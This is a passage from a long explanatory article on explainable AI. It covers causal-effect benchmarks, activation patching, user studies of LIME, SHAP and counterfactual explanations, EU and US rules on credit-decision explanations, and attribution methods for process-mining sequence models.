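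The two benchmarks also measure different effects. CEBaB's editors changed one concept and kept the others fixed, whereas an intervention in LIBERTy also changes the concepts that depend on the first one. In the job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience. In the loan example, CEBaB's approach would raise the applicant's income and keep savings fixed, while LIBERTy's would let savings change too. The language model that wrote the counterfactuals was told which concepts could change as a result but did not have the equations, so it had to guess by how much.

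The best matching method may also have had an advantage. Its error was only 0.16 when the tested model was DeBERTa, a network of a similar type trained on the same task. For GPT-4o, which had no such training, the ranking stayed the same but the method lost most of its lead, with an error of 0.48 compared with 0.53 for general text similarity.

Toker and colleagues also checked whether the methods could identify the three concepts with the largest average effects on a model. In the examples they report, every method missed at least one. For GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants, the correct three were work experience, education and race. The best matching method replaced race with age, and the generated counterfactuals replaced it with socioeconomic status, so either would have misled someone checking for racial bias.

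LIBERTy uses simplified causal models and synthetic texts, so the ranking of explainers could differ on texts written by people. These limitations don't make the measured effects on the tested models wrong.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses concept effects to test the explanations that language models give for their own answers. It estimates these effects by removing or replacing concepts in questions from the BBQ and MedQA datasets. The estimates serve as the reference answer, but they are uncertain, so they are reported with 90% credible intervals.

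### Intervening inside the network

The methods so far change a model's input, but researchers with access to the network can also change what happens inside it. Activation patching does this with two inputs that lead to different outputs. For example, a language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinet" with "is". The steps are:

1. Run the network on both phrases and save the activations, the numbers that each internal component produces.
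2. Run it on "The keys to the cabinet" again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one from "The key to the cabinet".
3. Measure how far the preference for "are" over "is" changes.

If the preference changes a lot, the component carries information that affects the choice. The explanation is contrastive because it compares "are" with "is", and causal because step 2 is an intervention. The network's own calculations serve as the structural causal model, so nobody has to guess the equations, whereas they would for income and savings.

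Patching can still miss causes. If two components carry the same information and either is enough to produce the output, replacing only one doesn't change the output. This is the overdetermination problem from the forest fire example. The result of patching also depends on the second phrase, which acts as a baseline.

A large network has so many components that patching them one at a time is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output:

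estimated effect = (h′ − h) × ∂m/∂h

Here h is the component's activation on the original input, h′ is its activation on the second input, and m is the output being measured, such as the preference for "are". The gradient comes from the original run. Two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation are enough for all components.

The estimate is exact if the output responds linearly to the activation, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the output is flat around the original value of h, as in the capped model used to explain Integrated Gradients. The gradient there is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect, even if the real patch would change the output a lot. Applying Integrated Gradients to the activation instead of an input corrects this.

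In 2025 Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding relevant parts of language models on four tasks and five models. One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task. Attribution-based methods and methods that learn which components to switch off did best. The other part tests methods for finding where a network stores a particular variable. A method trained with examples of that variable did best, while features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into simpler parts, did no better than individual neurons.

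A gradient approximation can therefore help researchers choose which components to examine. They still need to check its estimate for any one component, which they can do with a single run of real activation patching.

### Contrastive explanations made of concepts

Logic-based explanations of an image classifier would list pixels, which mean little to most people. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) instead use concepts inside the network. Their abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased. Their contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that changes the prediction when erased.

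The method finds the concepts with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. For example, the phrase "a harbour" gives a direction in CLIP's space, and a linear map connects that space to the network being explained. The method then uses an erasure technique to remove the chosen concepts from the network's internal representation of the image, and the final part of the network makes a new prediction.

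For some correctly classified ships, "harbour" alone was enough to keep the prediction, and for some deer, "forest" was enough. As with the wolves in the snow, these explanations suggest that the classifier may rely on the background.

Checking every combination of hundreds of concepts would be impossible, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one, which lets them check a set of concepts with one run. The assumption would fail if, for example, restoring "water" to a picture of a deer by a lake made the network predict "ship". They report experimental support for it, but a guarantee that depends on it is weaker than one that covers every input.

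The results also depend on how concepts are erased. For correctly classified cars, one search algorithm found an average of about 1,602 contrastive explanations per image with one erasure method, 167 with another and 56 with a third. Time limits may account for some of the difference, but an erasure method can also alter concepts it was supposed to leave alone. With the VGG19 network, one method often changed the prediction before it had erased anything, so Canizales and colleagues excluded it.

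The explanations are evaluated by how well they apply to other images of the same kind, how many images a small set of them covers, and how plausible their concepts are. These properties are useful, but none shows that the network really used the concept "harbour". Testing this would require a network with known concepts, or images in which only the harbour had changed.

### Which comparisons are fair?

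Two explanations can compete fairly on accuracy only if they are meant to predict the same effect and have the same information about it. Few of the comparisons above meet both conditions:

| Comparison | Same effect? | Same information? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and plain gradients in removal tests | only if both use the baseline that fills in removed features | yes |
| S-Learner and concept matching on CEBaB | yes | largely |
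| ConceptSHAP and concept matching on CEBaB | no | no |
| Different matching methods on LIBERTy | yes | mostly |
| Generated counterfactuals and matching on LIBERTy | yes | no, since matching has texts from the same source |
| Attribution patching and activation patching | yes | yes |

The comparison between generated counterfactuals and matching is still useful to someone with a large collection of similar texts, who can choose either method. It is less informative when no such collection exists.

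Errors from different benchmarks aren't comparable either. Language-model counterfactuals had an error of about 0.3 on CEBaB and 0.55 on LIBERTy, but the two benchmarks used different texts, tested different models and measured different effects.

None of these tests compares ordinary SHAP scores, nearest counterfactuals and causal Shapley values on the same tabular dataset. Such a test would need a known model, known equations for its inputs and a separate score for each question.

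## Which explanations help people most?

An accurate explanation may not help its reader, so researchers have to test explanations with people to see whether they help. These studies measure at least four different things.

An explanation could affect a bank employee who reviews the loan model's predictions in four ways. It could help them predict the model's output, such as whether it would also refuse the next applicant. It could help them make better decisions, so that more of the borrowers they approve repay. It could help them rely on the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Or it could leave them satisfied, which is the easiest effect to measure because researchers can just ask the employee.

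Success on one of these does not imply success on another. If the model is right 90% of the time, an employee who copies every prediction will usually make good decisions but catch none of the model's errors. They may also be pleased with explanations they never read closely.

Many explanation methods have never been tested with users. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation. Only 21% of the papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested the specific properties of the method they proposed.

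### Predicting the model

LIME and SHAP scores look alike, but they may not help people equally. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) gave people recruited online two tasks. In one, participants judged whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. In the other, they judged whether the model's training data contained a fault, which replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age. Each group of 20 people practised on 15 questions with feedback, then answered 15 more without it.

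| Explanation | Would the output rise? | Was the data faulty? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% correct | 48.0% correct |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 67.4% |
| Generalised additive model | 45.7% | 64.4% |
| None | 48.6% | 40.7% |

A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves themselves serve as the explanation.

The first column fits Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, since a SHAP score doesn't necessarily show which way the output moves near the input. Chen and colleagues also have evidence that the SHAP scores held little of the information that the question required. They trained a program to answer the same questions from the same material as the participants, and after 1,000 practice examples it was right 99.7% of the time with LIME but only 64.9% of the time with SHAP. Participants might also have misread the scores, but this result suggests that misreading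 was not the main problem.

The order reversed for the faulty data, where participants saw plots of the explanations for 1,000 people at once. The percentages are uncertain because each group had only 20 participants, and the 95% interval for LIME in the first task runs from about 57% to 82%. But the reversal is large enough to show that a lender needs to decide what its staff need to find out before it chooses an explainer.

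In a more common test, people predict the model's output itself. Hase and Bansal ran a test of this kind in 2020, and Chen and colleagues report that accuracy was 81.9% with LIME, 75.8% with Anchors (the if-then rules described earlier) and 70.7% with no explanation. The margins of error were 7 to 9 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that LIME helps people more than Anchors does.

Warren and colleagues compared counterfactual and causal explanations in a study with 127 people. A simulated app predicted whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving, based on their weight and gender, how much and how long they drank, and whether they had eaten. One group read counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another group read causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank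 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone predicted 40 cases with feedback and 40 more without feedback or explanations.

Across both parts, people were right 63.6% of the time with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with no explanation. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.003), but the causal group did not differ significantly from either. On average, the counterfactual group got about two more answers right out of 40 than the control group.

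In this study, a "causal" explanation means a sentence with the word "because". The study did not test structural causal models or causal Shapley values. The counterfactual sentences also contained more information, since they gave a second value of the feature that would change the app's answer. With practice, people improved on gender and on whether someone had eaten, but not on weight, drinks or time. That is discouraging for lending, where the important features are usually amounts.

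Other results are mixed. According to Warren and colleagues, van der Waa and co-authors tested two kinds of contrastive explanation in a simulated app for insulin doses. Neither helped people predict the app's advice, although contrastive rules made people feel they understood it better. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) concludes that familiarity with the subject, the framing of the task and the type of feature can affect the results more than the explanations do.

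### Loan decisions from an event log

Early user studies in process monitoring mainly tested whether people could read the explanations. In *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics* (2022), Galanti, de Leoni and colleagues gave 18 tasks to 20 people with some knowledge of process mining, using a commercial tool that displays Shapley values. Average accuracy was 86%. Some tasks only required finding a number on the screen, and everyone correctly found a case's current cost. Accuracy was lowest, at 58%, when participants had to explain a bar labelled "Current Cost > 18.82", which confused people because the tool was also predicting a cost. The study did not include any other kind of explanation, and an earlier study by Rizzi and colleagues had only eight participants.

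In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared how three kinds of explanation affected people's actual decisions. They trained a random forest on loan applications from a Dutch financial institution, adding some invented applicant details, such as income and credit score. They picked four cases, two that the model predicted correctly and two that it got wrong. The 179 participants included students, researchers and people recruited online, and 107 had never worked with process mining.

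Each participant saw a prediction, decided whether to accept or reject the loan, read an explanation, and decided again. The explanations came from LIME, Anchors or DiCE, which supplies counterfactuals. Half the participants read that the model was 96% accurate and the other half that it was 63% accurate, although the model was the same. The three methods and two stated accuracies made six groups of about 30 people. The table shows each group's average number of correct decisions and of decisions that matched the model's prediction, both out of four.

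| Stated accuracy | Explanation | Correct before | Correct after | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | LIME | 2.14 | 2.21 | 3.17 | 2.90 |
| 96% | Anchors | 2.27 | 2.23 | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| 96% | DiCE | 1.70 | 1.85 | 3.59 | 3.41 |
| 63% | LIME | 2.13 | 2.45 | 3.42 | 3.16 |
| 63% | Anchors | 2.39 | 2.52 | 3.29 | 3.23 |
| 63% | DiCE | 2.39 | 2.84 | 3.16 | 3.48 |

Chae and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals were particularly effective. With the two levels of stated accuracy combined, correct decisions rose by 0.31 with counterfactuals (p = 0.002). The changes with LIME (p = 0.096) and Anchors (p = 0.689) were not statistically significant.

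This conclusion does not follow from those tests. Each test compares a group with its own earlier answers, so a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not show that the two changes differ. The rise with LIME was about 0.20, so counterfactuals were ahead by only 0.11. The published effect sizes imply a standard error of about 0.15 for that difference, so chance could easily have produced it. The lead over Anchors was larger, at 0.26 with a standard error of about 0.16, but it was also not significant at the usual threshold.

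The groups also differed before anyone had seen an explanation. With a stated accuracy of 96%, the people who were about to receive counterfactuals averaged 1.70 correct decisions, compared with 2.14 and 2.27 in the other two groups. This gap must come from who happened to be in each group. The counterfactual group still had the lowest score afterwards. It also accounts for most of another reported finding, that people made better decisions at first when they believed the model was less accurate. Without the two counterfactual groups, the starting averages are almost the same, at about 2.20 and 2.26.

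Two of the reported averages also add up to more than the scoring allows. Agreeing with a correct prediction adds one to both scores, while any decision about a wrong prediction adds one to only one of them. With two correct and two wrong predictions, the scores can therefore total at most 6. For the people who received counterfactuals with a stated accuracy of 63%, the averages after the explanation are 2.84 and 3.48, which total 6.32. Either one of these figures is wrong or the cases were not as described, and this group produced most of the gain.

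The trial therefore justifies testing counterfactuals on more people and cases, but a bank should not choose an explainer based on it. Participants were also least satisfied with counterfactuals, rating them 3.41 and 3.19 out of 5 on average, and most satisfied with Anchors, which they rated 3.80 and 3.61.

### Relying on the model only when it is right

Before receiving the explanations, participants in that trial agreed with more than three of the four predictions on average, although only two were correct. Participants who copied all four would have scored 2, close to what most groups scored.

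LIME reduced agreement with the model's predictions by 0.27 decisions (p = 0.025). This could mean that people became more careful or just more suspicious. We can tell which from the averages, because the number of wrong predictions that someone accepts is (agreement − correct decisions + 2) / 2. For the two LIME groups together, this number fell from about 1.58 to 1.35, while agreement with the correct predictions hardly changed. A bank would want this kind of change, but the trial did not test this particular difference and used only four cases.

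*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and co-authors tested explanations on a table of personal data and on texts. Highlighting features did not help, and on the table, people who saw highlighted features did worse on average than the control group. Showing people similar examples was the only approach that improved their overall performance on either task. This gives some support to explaining by comparison, because a similar example gives the reader a real case to compare with, like the neighbour who got the loan, though the examples were not counterfactuals.

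An explanation can also make people better at the task, so they depend less on the model later. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* with 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates for her. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, while a contrastive one said that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

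The foil in that explanation came from a model of what people without training usually answer. If people want contrasts, as Miller argues, this foil should work better than an arbitrary one, because it addresses the mistake the reader is likely to make. In other groups, the foil was a random exercise or the answer the participant had just given. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then five more alone.

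| Help received | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random answer | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

People who saw contrasts with the predicted answer did better afterwards than those who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). Unlike the comparison of LIME and DiCE, this is a direct test between groups, corrected for the number of tests. The difference was modest, less than half a question out of five, and Buçinca and colleagues measured it immediately after the practice. Contrasts with the predicted answer were not significantly better than contrasts with a random answer (p = 0.09) or with the participant's own.

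Contrastive explanations did not make people more accurate while they had the AI's help, or less likely to follow wrong advice. On questions where the AI was wrong, people with its help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. The study's design made it hard for explanations that contrast the AI's answer with a predicted answer to do better on these questions. Whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted answer was wrong too, so neither of the two exercises shown was correct.

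The "ordinary" explanations were sentences written by a language model, not SHAP or LIME scores, and they were more about exercise than about how a model works. The study therefore supports building explanations around a likely misunderstanding, but it does not show that contrastive methods work better than feature attribution.

Counterfactuals may also be more useful when people make their own decisions than when they predict a model's. *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, a thesis on the same kinds of explanation that Warren and colleagues compared, reports that people made their own decisions more accurately with counterfactuals than with causal explanations when the AI system was correct. Counterfactuals gave no such advantage with a system that made mistakes, which is when a bank employee would most need help.

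Larger reviews do not show a general benefit either. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI systems and found that adding explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. An average across so many tasks can hide explanations that help with one task and harm performance on another, as the results for LIME and SHAP suggest. Still, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that their explanations improve decisions.

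### Satisfaction as a guide

In the study of drink-driving predictions, people found counterfactuals more satisfying than causal explanations and trusted them more, even though the two led to similar accuracy. Causal explanations got the lowest average ratings, below those of the control group, which received no reasons. In the loan cases, however, counterfactuals got the lowest ratings.

These results need not conflict, because people rated counterfactuals against different alternatives. "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units" repeats a number already on the screen, so a counterfactual that adds a second number easily looks better. An Anchors rule is a stronger alternative because it states the conditions for a decision.

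Sometimes causal and counterfactual explanations differ only in wording. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) describes a study that compares people's preferences for the two across six scenes in smart buildings, where an automated system might, for example, leave something switched off. In one scene, the user could not change any of the conditions behind the system's behaviour, so the two explanations contained the same information. A preference between them in that scene would not show which one teaches people more.

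If a bank wants its employees to catch errors, it should measure how many errors they catch. Satisfaction is also worth measuring, since people may ignore explanations they dislike, but it can't replace the other outcomes.

### Beliefs about causes in the world

An explanation can help someone understand a model and still mislead them about the world outside it. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this with a fictional friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. An AI system predicts that Tom earns less than £30,000. One group of participants read only this prediction. Another also read counterfactuals about nine features, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. A third group did not hear about any AI system.

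Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, whether people with each feature, such as owning a plant, tend to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary. The first rating measures belief in a correlation and the second measures belief in a cause. In the first experiment, with 93 people, counterfactuals raised the causal rating significantly compared with both other groups, but did not significantly raise the correlation rating above that of the group that saw only the prediction.

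The effect appeared for every feature except education and working in the private or public sector, which participants already believed to affect pay. The features that showed it included some that are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause it, such as renting a penthouse.

A second experiment, with 271 people, replicated the result and tested a remedy. Some participants also read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that explanations of their predictions describe those correlations, not the causes of a higher salary. Among people who saw counterfactuals, the note significantly lowered the recommendations (p = 0.01), to about the same level as among people who saw only the prediction.

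Tešić and Hahn wrote the counterfactuals themselves, and changing any one of the nine features was enough to change the prediction, which would be unusual for a real model. They also did not test feature attribution, so their experiments do not show that counterfactuals mislead people more. A bar chart with a tall bar for "office plant" might mislead them just as much. The results still show that a lender should not present "with savings of 7 you would have been approved" without a warning, because a reader may well take it to mean that moving money into a savings account makes someone a safer borrower.

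### What the law requires for people subject to decisions

Most of these participants were judging other people, usually fictional ones. Someone who has been refused a loan is in a weaker position, because the lender chooses what to explain and how. Laws in the European Union and the United States limit that choice.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case from Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the EU's data protection regulation entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that claims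 the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

This largely settles the old dispute about whether the regulation contains a right to an explanation, at least for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a definition of a counterfactual explanation. The bank could tell our applicant, for example, that savings of 7 or an income of 55 would have led to approval. Giving only the savings figure would be a poor answer because it would not reveal that the bank had also used income.

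Feature attribution could supply the list of data, as long as it averages features independently so that it gives no credit to data the model never used.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a human makes the final decision. If the decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

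The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and most of the duties for those systems, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not list Article 86 among the delayed provisions, but the right covers only high-risk systems, so it is hard to use before the rules defining those systems apply. A delay would therefore make it debatable when applicants can rely on the right.

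No explainer can produce everything that Article 86 requires, because the system's role in the decision depends on the bank's procedure, such as whether an employee can overrule the score and how often that happens. For the main elements of the decision, an attribution is a natural starting point, and a counterfactual can show whether changing those elements would have changed the result. If the employee refused the loan for a reason of their own, an explanation of the model would not explain the refusal.

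American lenders have had a more specific rule for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary says that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

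The commentary also accepts two ways of choosing the reasons, and both resemble feature attribution. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The second baseline compares the applicant with people who got the loan. In the bank's records, the two averages happen to be the same, so both methods give income as the main reason and savings as the next.

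A nearest counterfactual alone would not meet this rule. "Savings of 7 would have been enough" leaves out income, which was the larger reason. But a notice that meets the rule can still be of little practical use, because the commentary does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Our applicant might receive a letter that lists only "income" and "savings", with no figures to aim for.

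A lender could easily send both the principal reasons and a counterfactual, with a note that both describe the model and not what makes people repay. None of these rules requires the lender to work out how a raise would affect the applicant's savings, so applicants may have to estimate that themselves, even with a fully compliant explanation.

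## What goes wrong when attribution is applied to event logs and other sequences?

The bank's loan formula always receives the same two inputs, but a model that predicts the outcome of a running case receives a trace that grows with every step. Someone must first turn the trace into numbers, and how they do this determines what an attribution can score.

### From a trace to model input

Suppose an applicant sent the wrong payslip, so the bank had to ask again:

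⟨receive application, request payslip, check credit, request payslip⟩

The only other activity at this stage is "verify income", which has not happened yet. *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues, 2017) describes the first three encodings below. The last row shows the same trace as input to a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time.

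| Encoding | What the model receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | request payslip | everything earlier |
| Counts | receive 1, request payslip 2, check credit 1, verify income 0 | the order |
| One-hot by position | four numbers per position, with a 1 for the activity that happened there and 0 for the rest | nothing about the steps |
| Recurrent network | the four steps in turn | nothing at first, but its memory of early steps may fade |

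If events are encoded as counts, this trace looks identical to one in which the bank checked credit first and then requested the payslip twice in a row. An attribution for a model that uses counts cannot assign importance to the order of events, and it would be wrong to do so, because the order was never in the model's input.

One-hot encoding by position keeps the order of events, but longer traces need more numbers. The bank can train a separate model for each length or pad short traces with empty steps. *Deep Learning for Predictive Business Process Monitoring* describes two kinds of padding, one that keeps only the most recent events and one that makes every input as long as the longest trace.

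All of these encodings also lose the time between steps unless someone adds it as a feature. Vazifehdoostirani, Buliga and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-oriented local explanation using context-aware process patterns*, invent a case in which sepsis patients have two blood tests in the same order. The model predicts discharge if the second test comes more than two hours after the first, and a return to the emergency room if it comes within 45 minutes. An explanation that mentions only the tests and their order would leave out why the predictions differ.

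### Too many features

The number of one-hot features is the length of the longest trace times the number of activities. Our trace needs 4 × 4 = 16 features. One of the loan datasets that Yaacov and colleagues used has up to 180 events per trace and 26 activities, which gives 4,680 features. Another dataset, with traces of up to 1,814 events and 251 activities, would need over 455,000.

Yaacov and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP on 22 process datasets. With a neural network as the model, it ran out of memory on 12 of them, even with memory-saving settings. The number of features only partly explains these failures, because SHAP finished on a dataset with about 52,000 features but failed on the loan dataset, which has 4,680. LIME finished on all 22, but finishing does not guarantee that it sampled enough altered inputs to give a reliable answer.

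### Traces that could never happen

If an explainer switches the 16 one-hot features on and off independently, it can produce 65,536 combinations. Only 256 of them have exactly one activity in each position. In the others, the bank does two things at once or nothing in at least one position. Most of the 256 are also impossible, such as those in which the bank verifies income without requesting a payslip. The model's outputs for these impossible inputs still affect the attribution scores.

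Changing other features can also make a trace invalid. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) trained networks whose inputs included each event's position number. Changing one of those numbers could put the fourth event before the third, so their method always keeps them fixed. An explainer can also change the details of padding steps, which represent no event.

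Bassan and colleagues also tested the rules that Anchors produces for networks that predict the next activity. On three of the four logs, fewer than 17% of the rules passed a check of whether they were sufficient for the prediction, and on the fourth about half did. However, the check filled in the remaining features at random from a uniform distribution, which can produce impossible traces. The low pass rates therefore show that the rules fail on arbitrary inputs, but they don't measure how often the rules would fail on real cases.

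### What happened and when it happened

A step can matter because of what it is, when it occurs, or both. Suppose a model adds 5 points of risk for a payslip request, plus 2 points times the request's position in the trace, so a request in third place adds 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. If a removed step adds no points, SHAP gives the request a score of 11. It would give the same score to a step that adds 11 points wherever it occurs, although making the request earlier would have lowered the applicant's risk only in the first case.

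Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, separate these effects by moving features as well as removing them. For each feature and each position, OrdShap calculates the feature's average contribution at that position, over all subsets and orders of the other features. It then summarises these contributions in two numbers:

- **Value importance** is the average contribution over all positions.
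- **Position importance** is the slope of a straight line fitted to the contributions, so it is positive if the feature adds more when it comes later.

In a three-step trace, the payslip request contributes 7, 9 or 11 points depending on its position. Its value importance is 9 and its position importance is 2. The step that always adds 11 points has a value importance of 11 and a position importance of 0.

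An item's position can also hide its contribution completely. In an example from Hill and colleagues, someone draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise, and gloves are worth something only as a left-right pair. Every ordinary Shapley value is zero because no subset of these items has any value in this order. If the order can change, the payoffs give each hat a value importance of 0.75 and the bag 2.25, while the gloves still get zero.

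Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap on hospital records and film reviews. Moving features earlier or later according to OrdShap's position importance scores generally raised the model's confidence in its prediction or left it unchanged. Moving them according to scores from LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients usually lowered it, but those scores are not designed to show which way to move a feature. For the reviews, moving sentences made little difference with any method, so the model apparently hardly used their order.

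OrdShap's value scores were also better than those of other methods in most tests, though often only slightly. When the researchers kept only the top-ranked features and shuffled them, OrdShap scored 0.913 on one hospital task and the best alternative scored 0.906. Shuffling favours OrdShap because it averages over different orders.

OrdShap relies on shuffling the steps of a sequence, which many business processes do not allow. Hill and colleagues assume by default that every feature can move to every position, though they also describe an extension for steps that must stay together. OrdShap therefore suits film reviews and some hospital tests better than a loan process, where most orders of the steps could never occur.

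### Explaining a recurrent network

A recurrent network carries information from earlier steps in a set of numbers called its hidden state. If an explainer changes only the latest event and leaves the hidden state alone, it gives that event all the credit.

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) introduced TimeSHAP, which changes the whole sequence instead. It treats the input as a table with a row for each feature and a column for each event. It removes an event by replacing its column with average values, and removes a feature from every event by replacing its row in the same way. It then uses Kernel SHAP to calculate scores for the events or the features.

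Because the number of combinations doubles with every event, TimeSHAP groups old events together:

1. Split the sequence just before the latest event, and treat the older and newer parts as two features.
2. Calculate their Shapley values, which takes only four combinations.
3. Move the split back one event at a time until the older part's score is close enough to zero.
4. Keep that older part as a single feature and score the remaining events separately.

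Grouping old events saves a lot of computation, but it can hide important ones if their positive and negative effects cancel out.

Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a network that detects when criminals have taken over a bank account. The grouping they chose cut the median number of events to score from 138.5 to 14 and raised the share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation from 10% to 58%. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.71 times their mean to 0.98 times. Despite this large improvement, scores that vary by about as much as their mean are still unreliable for a single customer.

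On average, earlier events accounted for 59% of the score, which an explainer that considered only the latest event would have missed. The customer's age also had a high score. A later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older customers more often. The attribution alone could not have established this, because age could also score high if older people are more often victims of fraud.

TimeSHAP explains one prediction at the end of a sequence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends it to models that predict at every time step, such as those that monitor intensive care patients. The extended method explains each prediction from the steps up to that point.

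### Credit divided along a chain of steps

One of the fraud cases followed a familiar pattern, in which someone changes the account settings, logs in and then moves money. TimeSHAP gave the settings change a score of 0.48, the login 0.05, and the next two transactions 0.09 and 0.24. The transaction being examined got only 0.001, because the earlier events were already enough for the model to flag the account.

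These scores do not show what would have happened if the bank had blocked the change of settings. Blocking it might have stopped the thief from logging in or moving money, which could have removed the later events' contributions too. The last transaction's score of 0.001 also does not mean that the transaction was legitimate.

The loan process has the same problem. Suppose the bank verifies income after every payslip request and never without one. The model adds 4 points of risk for the request and 6 for the verification. Shapley values that treat the steps as independent assign them 4 and 6 points. But if the request causes the verification, skipping the request would also prevent the verification and remove all 10 points.

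Asymmetric Shapley values that place the request first would give it all 10 points. The timestamps give the order of the steps but don't show that one caused the other, because a clerk's doubts about the applicant could have led to both.

### Scoring segments instead of steps

Event-level scores can also be hard to read when a trace has dozens of steps. Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, therefore divide a trace into segments and calculate one SHAP value for each.

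The method first measures how often each activity in the event log directly follows each other activity. It gives a transition with probability p a score of −log p, so rarer transitions score higher. Cutting the trace at a transition removes its score but adds a fixed penalty, and the algorithm searches for the set of cuts with the lowest total. With natural logarithms, a transition with probability 80% scores 0.22 and one with probability 2% scores 3.9. With a penalty of 2, the algorithm would cut at the second but not at the first.

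Sahatova and colleagues tested this segmentation method on the first 30 events of real cases. In a loan log, it divided a typical correctly predicted case into about eight segments. This leaves SHAP with 2⁸ = 256 combinations to evaluate, instead of more than a billion for 30 separate events. The ten most common ways of dividing a case covered 81% of correctly predicted customer acceptances, but only 42% of correctly predicted cancellations. Segments with repeated loan offers pushed the prediction towards cancellation, and the last offer often had the strongest effect.

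That is useful to a process analyst, but it does not prove that repeated offers cause customers to cancel, because hesitant customers may both ask for more offers and cancel more often.

The method worked much worse on a municipal log with 283 activities. Almost every transition was rare, so the algorithm cut each 30-event trace into about 13 pieces of roughly two events. The patterns differed from case to case, so there was little to compare.

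To test faithfulness, Sahatova and colleagues replaced the top-ranked parts of each trace, covering 40% of its length, and measured the relative change in the prediction. They then did the same with the low-ranked parts. A good ranking should give a large change the first time and a small one the second. These are the results for the loan log:

| Predicted outcome | Unit | Top-ranked parts replaced | Low-ranked parts replaced |
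|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | single events | 0.909 | 0.525 |
| Accepted | segments | 1.278 | 0.233 |
| Cancelled | single events | 0.832 | 0.005 |
| Cancelled | segments | 0.769 | 0.008 |

Sahatova and colleagues conclude that event-level scores are slightly more faithful. This fits the results for predicted cancellations, but segments did better on both measures for predicted acceptances. The acceptance results varied so much between cases that I would not claim either method is clearly better. The researchers also describe segments as easier to understand, but they did not test this with users.

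Using segments does not prevent impossible traces either. When SHAP removes a segment, it fills the gap with copies of one typical event, so an altered loan case might contain the same activity five times in a row.

### Faithfulness and stability on process predictions

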